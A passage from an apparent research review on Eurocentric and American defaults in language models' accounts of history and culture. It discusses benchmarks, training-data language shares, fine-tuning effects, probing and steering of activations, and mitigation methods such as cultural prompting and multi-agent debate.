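| East and South-East Asia | 44.7% | 44.1% | 39.0% | 38.9% |
| Europe | 44.4% | 43.4% | 41.0% | 37.9% |
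| Sub-Saharan Africa | 42.6% | 40.8% | 35.8% | 34.9% |
| Oceania | 38.0% | 40.5% | 37.3% | 32.8% |

Europe ranked sixth of eight regions for three of these models and fourth for Llama. Peter Turchin, who leads the Seshat project, nevertheless said in Complexity Science Hub's *Can ChatGPT Pass a PhD-Level History Test?* that models are much more limited on societies outside North America and Western Europe. The regional scores support this claim for sub-Saharan Africa and Oceania, but not for Asia or Latin America.

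The region names are misleading. "North America" covers the Finger Lakes and Cahokia, mostly before colonisation, so a high score there reflects knowledge of Indigenous societies and is not evidence of an American default. "Europe" includes the Lena River valley in Siberia as well as Crete, Iceland and the areas around Rome and Paris. Only the Ghanaian coast and the inland delta of the Niger represent sub-Saharan Africa. The models also did worse on recent periods. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 55.3% for 8000–6000 BCE to 38.7% for the period since 1500, and the regional averages do not adjust for this.

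Many of Seshat's categories, such as writing, courts, levels of administration and military equipment, would have been familiar to a Victorian lawyer. A databank can record whether Hawaii had writing without treating writing as a measure of worth, and Seshat's designers say they worked to avoid Eurocentrism. But the benchmark only tests whether a model knows that Hawaii had no writing. A model could answer every question correctly and still call Hawaii uncivilised for lacking it. Models can also misdescribe the writing that other peoples do have. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four models gave the same misleading picture of minority scripts.

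Nobody seems to have published results for newer models on HiST-LLM. The team said it hoped to test OpenAI's o3, but Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry, *HiST-LLM*, still lists only the original seven models. *Reasoning4Sciences*, a review from June 2026, found no systematic comparison between reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) and other models on historical tasks. The scores therefore date from 2024 and are a poor guide to what current models know.

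Results on other benchmarks are less even. Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five history tests and found that models did far worse on global topics than on Western ones, on open questions than on multiple-choice ones, and on questions they had not seen in training than on ones they might have. With only five tests, it is hard to say how much of the decline comes from the topics. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026), which tests models on Polish school-leaving exams, cites an earlier benchmark on which models did worse with non-Anglophone material, including French. That would be a bias towards the English-speaking world rather than Europe as a whole.

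*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) tested models on China's imperial examinations. Those trained on large amounts of Chinese text did better than two American models, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-OSS-120B, and the researchers attribute this to the training text. But general ability could account for some of the gap, since those two are far from the strongest American models, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro was also among the leaders.

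### What a history of the world includes

Models can leave out a society even when they have information about it. In a 2024 South China Morning Post article, *We must decolonise AI to overcome cultural bias in the classroom*, Queenie Luo and Michael Puett, who study Chinese history at Harvard, described asking ChatGPT for an outline of world history. The section on the ancient world included Mesopotamia, China and the Indus Valley. Non-European history then dwindled, and the early modern section, covering roughly the sixteenth to nineteenth centuries, was almost entirely European. Other peoples reappeared in the modern section, mostly in their dealings with the West. Luo and Puett asked for several versions, and all of them centred on Europe.

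The sequence is close to Hegel's march of history from Asia to Europe. It also shows two of the five features of Eurocentric framing: it uses a European case where the question names no place, and it omits precedents from elsewhere. Luo and Puett list the economic revolution of Song China, the spread of literacy in Edo Japan and the adoption of Persian culture by the Delhi Sultanate and the Mughals. They call ChatGPT's values "Anglo-American", but they describe one of the clearest examples of a European default.

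It is also a single anecdote in an opinion article, which omits the prompts, the outlines and the version of ChatGPT that wrote them. Some emphasis on Europe is defensible for a period when European empires connected much of the world by force. An "almost exclusively European" focus is much harder to defend, because Europe had only about a fifth of the world's people in 1700.

Luo and Puett add that a better prompt would not help students, because they cannot ask for history they have never heard of. Repeating their request would be an easy and useful audit. An auditor could ask current models for an outline in a dozen languages, then count the entries for each region and century. The auditor could also count the entries that mention a society only because Europeans arrived there, which would reveal a subtler form of the same bias.

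How a model is set up also affects the history it writes. Werner (2026), in *AI's Personas and Historical Knowledge*, tested four systems in February 2026 with five questions from a Polish school textbook, *Europa. Nasza historia* ("Europe. Our History"). Two were ChatGPT, one with no special instructions and one playing an analytical researcher. The other two, Google's NotebookLM and an agent, worked from the textbook.

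Ordinary ChatGPT gave short, safe lists. In the role of a researcher, it separated claims about values from claims about facts. The agent wrote like a careful teacher. NotebookLM wrote fluent essays and, when asked for the arguments about Brexit, introduced the idea of rebuilding the "national soul". Access to a textbook made its answer about Stalin sound authoritative, but in a passage that otherwise made sense, it dated his turn to central planning to 1792 instead of 1927.

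Each system answered each question only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The pilot also can't show whether any of the systems defaults to Europe, because every question was about Europe or its ancient world. The most promising question for testing that is whether Alexander of Macedon deserves to be called "the Great". Zoroastrian texts from Iran call him "the accursed", and an auditor could count the answers that mention how the people he conquered remembered him.

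### Whose account of a conflict

In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) tested more directly which country's version of an event a model accepts. They collected 109 events from conflicts between the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China, including the First Opium War. Each prompt gave a neutral description of an event and two national viewpoints. The model could choose either viewpoint, call both equally correct or call both misleading.

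GPT-4o-mini chose the American viewpoint in 81% of answers when the other side was China, and in 76% when it was the Soviet Union or Britain. The result for Britain is the most useful here because it distinguishes a preference for the American viewpoint from a preference for European ones. Qwen2.5 72B, a Chinese model, also chose the American viewpoint more often than the British one, in 61% of answers.

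The researchers then told the models to answer as a "Chinese patriot". The table shows how this changed their choices between the United States and China. Where the first two figures do not add up to 100%, the remaining answers were neutral.

| Model | American view, ordinary prompt | Chinese view, ordinary prompt | Chinese view, as a "patriot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.0% | 19.0% | 95.2% |
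| GigaChat-Max (Russian) | 71.4% | 14.3% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31.0% | 21.4% | 92.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.6% | 23.8% | 92.9% |

Salnikov and colleagues describe this as a dramatic increase in bias. The answers did become more one-sided, but the prompt had asked for the Chinese perspective, so the models were following instructions. The persona result is best read as a warning about products that assign a model a national role without telling the user. The ordinary prompts are better evidence of a default. Adding a sentence that asked for unbiased answers barely changed GPT-4o-mini's preference for the American view of events involving China, which went from 81.0% to 83.3%.

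These percentages rest on few events. Only 14 concerned the United States and China, and each model judged each of them three times. Models helped draft some of the viewpoints, which the researchers then revised. Choosing the American statement was not a bias if it was more accurate for that event, and the study has no independent assessment of which statements were better supported. Its events come mainly from Wikipedia and feature only great powers. The Korean War, for instance, appears as a dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union, with no Korean viewpoint.

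### Effects on readers

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether slanted history changes what readers think. They had 1,912 Americans read summaries of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led American universities to set up departments of ethnic studies. The summaries, all factually accurate, came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote default, liberal and conservative versions. Readers then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these views from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

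| Summary | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 |

The default summaries moved opinion by 0.10 points, or 0.14 standard deviations. A randomly chosen reader of the default version would be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the summaries made no difference. The effect was statistically significant for the whole sample but not for liberals, moderates or conservatives separately.

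Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that the effects were modest but might accumulate over many uses of a chatbot, which the experiment did not test. The researchers deliberately chose little-known events. Karell expected no effect from famous ones, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, because people already hold firm views about them. Many readers know as little about the Kingdom of Kongo as about the Seattle strike, so accounts of African or Asian history might influence them in the same way.

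That is speculation, because the experiment measured whether readers' opinions became more liberal or conservative in the American sense, and both events took place in the United States. The experiment does not show that GPT-4o's history is Eurocentric or that Eurocentric history makes readers think less of other societies. The result for one event mildly suggests the opposite. The students of 1968 wanted universities to teach the histories of people of colour, and the default summaries moved readers slightly towards the liberal side on that event too.

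In a direct experiment, researchers would give each reader one of two accurate histories of printing, one opening with Gutenberg's workshop and the other with Bi Sheng's clay type. They would then ask the readers how much different parts of the world had contributed to modern technology, and ask again a month later.

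## Tracing where the framing arises

A Eurocentric default could enter at any stage of building a chatbot, though many researchers blame training text for what models write, as Kerche and colleagues do for most of their five types of bias. Developers first train a base model, which only predicts text. They then fine-tune it, usually first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on judgements of which of two answers is better (preference training).

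| Possible cause | What should follow if it is responsible |
|---|---|
| Mix of languages and sources in the raw text | The base model already has the default, and more text from elsewhere weakens it |
| Filtering of that text | Base models trained on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same text differ |
| Fine-tuning examples | The default changes when the base model learns from examples, and depends on which examples |
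| Ratings of answers | The default changes during preference training, towards what the raters like |

Researchers have compared models' choices of country and political opinions across these stages, but apparently not their judgements about which societies are civilised. The evidence on causes is therefore mostly about models' defaults, and only indirectly about how they rank societies.

### Text supply by language

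Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that developers use heavily to train language models. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) lists the shares of 24 languages in a snapshot from late 2025. The table gives ten of them.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,528 | 44.8% |
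| German | 134 | 6.0% |
| Japanese | 126 | 5.2% |
| Chinese | 1,184 | 5.2% |
| French | 312 | 4.5% |
| Greek | 13 | 0.49% |
| Hindi | 609 | 0.19% |
| Bengali | 284 | 0.11% |
| Swahili | 87 | 0.010% |
| Hausa | 94 | 0.003% |

Per speaker, German's share of the text is about 140 times Hindi's. Greek has about 180 times as much text as Hausa, although Hausa has seven times as many speakers.

*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) compares the strength of 7,613 living languages offline with their presence online. It classes about 2,000 of them, or 27%, as "Invisible Giants", which are strong in daily life but nearly absent from the web. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little presence on the platforms that matter most for training, while Icelandic has a disproportionately large presence for its roughly 320,000 speakers. The neglected languages are concentrated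 in Africa, Asia and the Indigenous regions of the Americas, while even small European languages tend to be well represented online. The term "Giants" is an exaggeration because a language counts as strong if it scores above the median, and most languages are small. Many of the 2,000 may have far fewer than a million speakers.

These figures show which languages supply the text, but not whose view of history it contains. People in Lagos and Delhi also write in English, and so do most of the critics of Eurocentrism quoted in this field. Counting how often training text treats Europe as the standard for other societies would be more useful but much harder.

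Filtering could make the imbalance worse. Before training, developers discard pages that look like spam or poor writing, and Khanna and Li argue that standards of "quality" developed in English-speaking settings put other languages at a disadvantage. This is plausible, but they did not test a filter. To test one, researchers would need to train two small models on the same pages, one with the filter and one without, and compare their answers.

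### Which country a model chooses

If raw text alone set the default, models should mostly choose the countries that appear most often in it. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues tested which countries models choose with 1,320 questions that name no place, 20 on each of 66 subjects. In a typical prompt, they asked what values shape family life "in region/place" and told the model to pick the place and answer briefly. They translated the questions into 23 more languages and put all 31,680 prompts to eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. They then used GPT-4o-mini to extract up to five countries from each answer. They checked 264 extractions by hand and found 98% correct.

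On average, 66% of answers were about a country where the prompt's language is official, ranging from 43% for Cohere's Command R to 78% for GPT-4o-mini. The share varied more by language than by model. Models chose an English-speaking country for 31% of the English prompts, but chose India, where Assamese is official, for 83% of the Assamese ones.

Outside those home countries, the models mentioned Japan most often, about 13,300 times, followed by the United States with about 9,500 mentions. India and China had about 3,900 each. France, Italy, Germany and Britain together had 9,800, roughly as many as the United States. Five models named Japan most often, two named the United States most often, and Gemini named both equally often. Even in English, where the United States counts as a home country, models named Japan 2,893 times and the United States 2,028 times.

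The order of countries changed with the subject. The United States led on geography and the economy, and Japan fell to third or fourth place on politics and history. France stood out on history and Greece on beliefs. The study comes closest to finding a European default in these two results.

The study measures which countries a model chooses as examples of a culture, which is different from measuring which countries it treats as the standard. A model told to pick any place may well pick one that people find interesting to read about, and questions such as "What traditional dances exist?" encourage that. A model could choose Japan most often and still judge Japan by how closely it followed Europe.

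The amount of text in each language explains some of the results. Models named an average of 157 different countries and regions in English but 38 in Amharic, and across the 24 languages this number rose with a language's share of Common Crawl (a rank correlation of 0.84). The amount of text does not explain Japan's lead, because German and Russian both have more text in Common Crawl than Japanese. English pages about Japan might explain it, but the researchers did not count them.

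### Before and after fine-tuning

To find out when the preference appears, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues put the English questions to eight base models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, and to the fine-tuned version of each. The table gives the average number of mentions per model.

| | Base models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 299 | 343 |
| Japan | 148 | 341 |
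| India | 146 | 92 |
| China | 70 | 97 |
| France, Italy, Britain and Germany together | 185 | 111 |
| Questions with no usable answer | 243 | 13 |

The researchers conclude that the first clear signs of the bias appear after supervised fine-tuning, not during the initial training on raw text. Their figures support this for Japan but mostly not for the United States, which the base models already mentioned twice as often as any other country. The base models also left far more questions unanswered, so rates per 100 usable answers give a fairer comparison. By that measure, mentions of the United States went from about 28 to 26 after fine-tuning, while mentions of Japan rose from 14 to 26. Fine-tuning made the models' examples less European, halving mentions of the four European countries from 17 to 8.5.

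The figures for China also point to fine-tuning. China's average rose only because of the three Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Their base versions named China no more often than the other base models did. After fine-tuning, mentions of China rose from 67 to 192 in the largest Qwen model and from 32 to 310 in the smallest, while they fell in all five models from other developers. The extra Chinese text in Qwen's training had no visible effect on the English answers until fine-tuning, which may be one reason why Chinese-developed models do not give answers close to China's in value surveys.

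Researchers can trace the framing more closely in the OLMo models because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, also releases the version between supervised fine-tuning and the final stage of training.

| Model | Country | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | United States | 97 | 520 | 566 |
| | Japan | 64 | 130 | 163 |
| OLMo 2 32B | United States | 216 | 390 | 368 |
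| | Japan | 61 | 361 | 221 |
| OLMo 3 7B | United States | 186 | 212 | 171 |
| | Japan | 35 | 395 | 478 |

The largest jumps came with supervised fine-tuning, and the last stage seldom reversed them. The United States gained most in OLMo 2 7B, and Japan gained most in OLMo 3 7B. The base figures for OLMo 3 are less reliable because the base model gave no usable answer to 608 of the 1,320 questions.

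A base model and its fine-tuned version have learned from the same raw text, so that text cannot by itself explain a difference between them, though it could supply the associations that fine-tuning brings out. Raw text probably accounts for much of the American default in most of these models, and fine-tuning probably added the preference for Japan. The fine-tuned models named more countries than the base models, 149 on average against 116, but spread their mentions less evenly. The comparison covers only English, and it used different prompts for the two kinds of model because base models need a few worked examples before they will answer a question. When the researchers tried the base-model prompt on three fine-tuned models, the preference for Japan and the United States remained.

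### Opinions copied from examples

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) show how quickly fine-tuning can set a model's opinions. They fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, each on one of two popular datasets: WildChat, which contains real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, or Alpaca, which contains instructions and answers written by a model. During training, they repeatedly asked the models 550 questions, such as whether to stop immigration, across 11 topics, and used GPT-4o to class each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

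The models took on the most common stance in their training examples, although neither WildChat nor Alpaca was meant to teach opinions about immigration. About 72% of the WildChat examples that bore on these topics were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. After training on WildChat, the smallest Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration had risen by 0.38, and it reached that level within the first 9% of the training steps. After training on Alpaca, its probability of giving a neutral answer had hardly changed, but its probability of giving a supportive one had risen by 0.15.

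A Eurocentric default could spread in the same way. If a chatbot's outlines of world history centre on Europe and another developer uses them as training examples, the new model will probably learn the same emphasis, whatever raw text it was first trained on. Bhatia and colleagues did not test this, since their topics were political and they did not study the initial training.

### What ratings can and cannot change

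Preference training changed the models' opinions less than supervised fine-tuning did. Bhatia and colleagues trained models with three common methods on two standard sets of rated answers, and found that the models mostly kept the stances they had learned in supervised fine-tuning. They call the change minimal, but that understates it for some topics. On climate change, one method raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.27.

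One of the methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO), shows why standard ratings change so little. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, training reduces

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B))])

Here π is the probability that the model gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. β is a constant, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when A becomes more likely relative to B. Training has little effect on whatever the two answers have in common, because it raises it in A and lowers it in B. In the standard sets, the preferred and rejected answers usually took a similar stance and differed in style. Similarly, a rater who sees two outlines of world history that both centre on Europe can reward only the better-written one.

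The team then wrote 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Using DPO to train a model to prefer the supportive answers raised its support for immigration by 0.53. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) barely changed that support, because PPO penalises the model for moving away from its earlier answers. Ratings can therefore change a default if the answers in each pair differ on it and the training method lets the model move far enough from its earlier answers.

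Bhatia and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by O'Mahony and colleagues and by Padmakumar and He, that link preference training to less variety in the words and ideas models produce. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (Khanuja, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a likely mechanism: developers combine many people's preferences into a single score, which averages out minority views. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a history that opens with Greece and 40% prefer one that opens with Mesopotamia. The Greek version gets the higher score, and a model that only maximises the score will write it every time.

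This fits the less even spread of countries in the fine-tuned models' answers, but in the OLMo models most of that change came before any ratings were used. None of these studies compared raters from different parts of the world, so they cannot show whether Western raters make models more Western.

### Reading a model's activations

Comparing stages shows when a default appears, but not how the model produces it. As a model processes text, each layer turns every word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations. Probing tests whether a simple classifier can extract specific information from these activations.

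Suppose a researcher has 200 sentences about daily life, half set in France and half in Mali, with all names of places removed. The researcher runs them through a model, records the activations at one layer, and fits a classifier on 160 of the sentences:

P(France) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, and w and b are weights that the classifier learns. With only two activations, h = (2, 1), and learned weights w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5, the sum is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and P(France) is about 0.82. The test is how well the classifier does on the 40 sentences it has not seen. If it gets 36 right, when guessing would get about 20, the activations contain information about the setting.

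Jackson, Li and Edelstein used this method on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026). They had it write 270 introductions to research articles, half as a British academic or student and half as a Chinese one. A probe trained on 216 of the texts identified the nationality of all 54 others. In cross-validation, which repeats the test on different parts of the training set, it was 96.8% accurate at the best layer. When they shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to 49.9%, so the probe had not just memorised noise.

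A reader would have noticed almost no difference between the texts produced by the British and Chinese versions of each prompt. Across the full texts, grammar did not differ significantly, and neither did features such as cautious wording, which appeared in 6.6% of the British sentences and 8.3% of the Chinese ones. A classifier that used only the words did worse than guessing, probably because the paired texts were so similar.

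Jackson and colleagues call the result "culturally hollow writing", but engineers from two countries may have good reason to write similar introductions in English. The prompts also stated the nationality, so the probe recovered information that was already in the prompt. The study shows that Gemma retains an assigned nationality, but not which nationality it defaults to when none is assigned.

Khanuja and colleagues looked for that unstated default. They first removed the country's name from statements about 22 countries and trained a probe to identify which country each statement described. On Gemma 2 9B, the probe scored 53.2 out of 100 for accuracy, compared with 4.5 for guessing. They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features have a recognisable subject, such as olive oil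 for the Mediterranean countries or tea for most of the 22.

The team built a profile of each country from the features that best distinguished the countries, then compared the profiles with the model's creative writing. When the prompt gave no cultural cue, 33.1% of the responses were closest to the United States and 26.9% to the United Kingdom. The default is English-speaking, and Britain is its only large European part. The list of countries limits the result because it includes separate entries for England, Scotland and the United Kingdom but no country in sub-Saharan Africa.

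### Changing what the probe finds

A model's activations can contain information that doesn't affect its answer. For example, a probe could probably detect whether a user typed a question in capital letters, even if the model would answer it the same way in lower case. Researchers therefore have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes too.

One way to trace where the framing arises is to switch off parts of the model. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each neuron, a single unit of the network, contributed to correct answers about everyday life in 16 countries. Switching off the most important neurons, fewer than 1% of the total, cut Qwen3 14B's score on new questions of this kind from 66% to 36%. Switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 65%. Scores on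 general language tests changed much less in most of the six models. When the team switched off the neurons tied most closely to Mexico, accuracy fell most on questions about Mexico, followed by questions about Spain.

The same researchers found that fine-tuning can also do harm when it has no cultural purpose. They trained Gemma 3 12B on ordinary language tasks. Its cultural scores fell when they updated the parts of the model with the most culture neurons, but hardly changed when they updated parts without any. A developer could therefore weaken a model's knowledge of other societies by accident.

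Researchers still disagree about where these neurons are. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) tried to separate neurons for culture from neurons for language and located the culture neurons mainly in the upper layers. Yamamoto and colleagues found culture neurons in the early and middle layers and could not reproduce the 2025 paper's result on Gemma. Both findings may be correct but concern different kinds of neurons, since a neuron that responds to a culture's typical words does not necessarily help the model answer questions about that culture.

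Researchers can also steer a model by calculating a direction v that separates one culture from others and adding it to the activations h while the model writes: h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. Khanuja and colleagues did this on Gemma 2 9B and compared the steered text with text from a prompt that only named the target country. Two judge models rated the steered text truer to the country in 48% of comparisons and less true in 24%. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a direction calculated from English prompts also worked in other languages, so at least part of the mechanism does not depend on the language.

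Other directions had less useful effects. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) moved three models across the map of survey values, but steering beyond a certain strength moved them no further. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) steered models with directions that represent languages. Answers to cultural questions improved for some regions and got worse for others, with no reliable gain overall. A direction that represents a language can therefore be a poor way to control what a model says about the people who speak it.

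### Knowledge that the answer ignores

A model may give a Western answer because it lacks information about other places, or because it has the information and doesn't use it. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) tested these two explanations on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B with 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries. In one situation, a guest hands the host a wrapped present. The custom recorded for Indonesia is to put it aside and open it later.

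When the prompt named no country, the models' advice matched the customs of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other 70. Naming the country cut this gap to 7 to 9 points, so the models already contained much of the knowledge missing from their default answers. Naming the United States changed the models' activations less than naming any other country, which suggests that their default was already close to an American setting. This is the most direct evidence of an American default in a model's activations, though it concerns manners rather than history.

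The researchers then added a false statement to the prompt, for example that people in Indonesia open gifts immediately. Llama gave the right advice in only 18% of cases, Gemma in 16% and Qwen in 43%. To test whether the false statement had erased the correct answer, the researchers blocked the models from using that statement when generating their answers. This raised Llama's success rate from 25.5% to 88.9% for situations it had answered correctly when told only the country. The models still had the knowledge but had followed the prompt instead.

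The models' advice depended heavily on how the prompt presented the false custom. When the prompt cited a guide to local customs, no model gave the right advice in more than 7.5% of cases. When the user expressed doubt about the claim, Llama gave the right advice in 43% of cases and Qwen in 91%.

Some Eurocentric framing could arise after training, from the question or from a document that the model reads before answering. For example, a chatbot that retrieves a colonial handbook on West Africa might repeat its judgements as fact, even if it would otherwise have described the region fairly. Arif and colleagues tested customs rather than historical judgements, but their results suggest that the problem would be worse when a source appears authoritative.

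## Reducing the framing in answers

A developer who wants less Eurocentric answers can change the prompt, have the model revise its draft, give it other sources or train it further. The table lists these remedies roughly from least to most expensive. Few tests of the remedies measured framing. Those that came closest scored interview scripts for an outsider's viewpoint, or open-ended answers for the range of cultures they drew on.

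| Remedy | Cost | What tests have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Asking which place the user means, or stating the scope | A sentence, or one more message | Nothing yet |
| Stating criteria before comparing societies | A few sentences | Nothing yet |
| Cultural prompting | 24 to 39 words in each prompt | Survey answers, word associations, names and foods |
| Written rules and revision | Up to several extra model calls | Viewpoint of interview scripts |
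| Debate among personas | About 11 model calls instead of one | Everyday customs, range of cultures in open answers |
| Retrieval of regional scholarship | A document collection and longer prompts | Viewpoint of interview scripts, using only Wikipedia and Reddit |
| Training on the more consistent language | One round of fine-tuning | Everyday knowledge |
| Separate goals for prompts with and without a culture | A round of fine-tuning for each language | Names, foods and similar items |
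| Learned steering | Fine-tuning on data from thousands of people | Word associations, survey answers, everyday knowledge |
| Regional models | Up to the cost of building a model | Values, default jurisdictions, cultural knowledge |

### Naming the place and the criteria

When an answer depends on a country that the user has not named, the model can ask which one, or answer and state which country the answer applies to. Wang and Suresh recommend both after their audit of default jurisdictions, but none of the three instructions they gave the models called for either, so nobody knows how large the effect would be. They also advise against inferring the country from the language of the prompt. Immigrants and international students often write in the language they know best, which may not be the language of the country whose rules they need.

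An auditor could measure the effect with the scoring rule that Ceron and colleagues used. An answer fails if it applies American law, money or institutions to a query with no sign of an American setting, unless it includes a prominent note that the information is American or a prompt to check local rules.

Under this rule, a model need only label its answer as European. That is reasonable for tax advice but not for history. Opening an outline of world history with "This outline concentrates on Europe" makes it more honest but leaves the content just as European. Models may also start asking for a location when it doesn't affect the answer. The rule also doesn't help with a question about which societies were civilised in a given century, because there is no missing country for the user to supply.

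For a comparison of that kind, the model can list its criteria before it names any society, then apply all of them to Europe as well. No published study seems to have tested this. Listing the criteria would probably make a ranking easier to challenge, since a reader who sees "written codes, cities and iron tools" can ask why the model chose those three. If the method fails, it will probably be because the model picks European institutions as its criteria, or lists broad criteria and ignores them when it chooses examples. An instruction to use only criteria that a society could meet without becoming more like Europe would address the first failure but not the second.

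Telling a model to reason step by step did not reduce cultural bias in one test. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, asked GPT-4o 100 questions about everyday customs and had eight models, including GPT-4o itself, judge whether each answer favoured a culture. On average, the judges found no cultural bias in 47.6% of its direct answers and 40.8% of the answers it gave after reasoning step by step.

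### Answering as someone from a named country

Researchers have tested cultural prompting more than any other remedy. Tao and colleagues repeated their survey test on the five GPT models, but told each model to answer as an average person born and living in a named country. They then measured how far the model's answers were from that country's on the map of survey values.

The answers moved closer to the country's own for 71% of countries with GPT-4o, 78% with GPT-4 and 81% with GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4o's average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57. Its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland, which it had matched almost exactly by default, rose from 0.20 to 2.43. The answers for Switzerland, Luxembourg, Andorra and Taiwan also got much worse. An application that added the prompt for every user would therefore have made some users' answers less accurate.

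These results date from 2024, and later tests are less encouraging. *CoCoA* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models rated a Western item above a local one as the ending of a sentence that called for the local one, such as a sentence about a typical Korean dessert drink. The tests covered ten language settings. Llama 3.1 8B preferred the Western item 36.4% of the time with no added prompt, 36.2% when the prompt gave it a local cultural background, and 36.9% when a longer prompt also told it to think about how that culture differs from Western ones. This version of Llama had not been trained to follow instructions, which may explain the lack of effect. But Qwen3 8B, which had been, barely changed either (41.7%, 41.1% and 41.7%).

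Cultural prompting did better on word associations. *From Word to World* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) scores, from 0 to 100, how well a model's associations with a cue word match those of people in four places. Naming China in the prompt raised Qwen2.5 7B's match with Chinese responses from 24.1 to 42.8. Naming the United States raised its match with American responses almost as much, from 35.9 to 50.7, even though its default responses were already closest to those. Part of the gain therefore probably came from describing the task more clearly.

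None of these tests asked about history. A prompt that makes a model answer as a Jordanian may change the opinions it gives on God or authority but leave its account of the Middle Ages full of manors and knights. Earlier research, cited in Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026), *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, found that such prompts often produce shallow stereotypes. They also help only users who know they need them, or whose country the application can identify.

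### Revision and debate

Wan and colleagues measured a gap in viewpoint between scripts for the United States and scripts for other countries. Adding their written rules for fair interviewing to the prompt cut this gap by 30% to 82%, depending on the model. Having one copy of the model criticise the draft and another rewrite it cut the gap by an average of 63%.

Much of this improvement, like the 78% cut in GPT-4o's gap, came from making the American scripts sound foreign too. With the rules alone, the share of American scripts with an outsider's viewpoint rose from 0–30% to 49–89%.

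Tan and colleagues gave copies of a model cultural identities instead of editing jobs. Their method, Multi-Agent Cultural Debate, works in three steps.

1. Five copies of the model answer the question, each in the role of a Western, East Asian, African, Middle Eastern or South Asian person.
2. Each copy reads the other four answers and revises its own, looking for common ground and turning culture-specific details into general principles.
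3. A further copy combines the five revised answers into one.

This method takes 11 calls to the model instead of one. With GPT-4o and English questions, the share of answers judged free of cultural bias rose from 47.6% to 57.6%. When a panel of judges with different cultural roles voted on each answer, the share rose from 69% to 86%. The gains in Chinese were smaller, from 52.8% to 59.4% and, with the panel, from 77% to 83%.

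The judges disagreed so much that the absolute figures mean little. One rated 10% of GPT-4o's direct answers free of bias, while another rated 99% of the same answers free of bias. The results also depended on the number of debate rounds. In a separate comparison with a single judge, one round scored 53%, two rounds 80% and three rounds 64%. These figures appear to come from Qwen3 8B, whose direct answers scored 63% with the same judge. If so, one round did worse than no debate and three rounds did about the same. Tan and colleagues ran each question only once.

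The roles themselves are a problem for reducing Eurocentric framing. The Western role is a town planner in Amsterdam whose listed values include "rational analysis". The Middle Eastern role is a caterer in Amman whose values are family honour, tradition, religious duty and hospitality. A debate about progress between these two would start from the contrast between modern and traditional peoples that the remedy is meant to remove. No role represents Latin America or Indigenous peoples. Searching for common ground also works better for questions about etiquette than for questions about history, where answers often need culture-specific details, such as how Inca officials kept accounts.

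Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues (2025), in *WorldView-Bench*, come closer to the subject. Their 175 open questions include some on history, such as whether museums should return artefacts taken in colonial times, and they list Eurocentrism among the faults they want to detect. GPT-4o sorted the cultural references in each answer into eight classes, such as Western, Islamic and African, with one class for everything else. Evenness was then

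S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

where pᵢ is the share of references in class i and n is the number of classes. S is 0 if all references belong to one class and 1 if they are spread equally. With eight classes, a split of 92% to 8% between two of them gives about 0.13.

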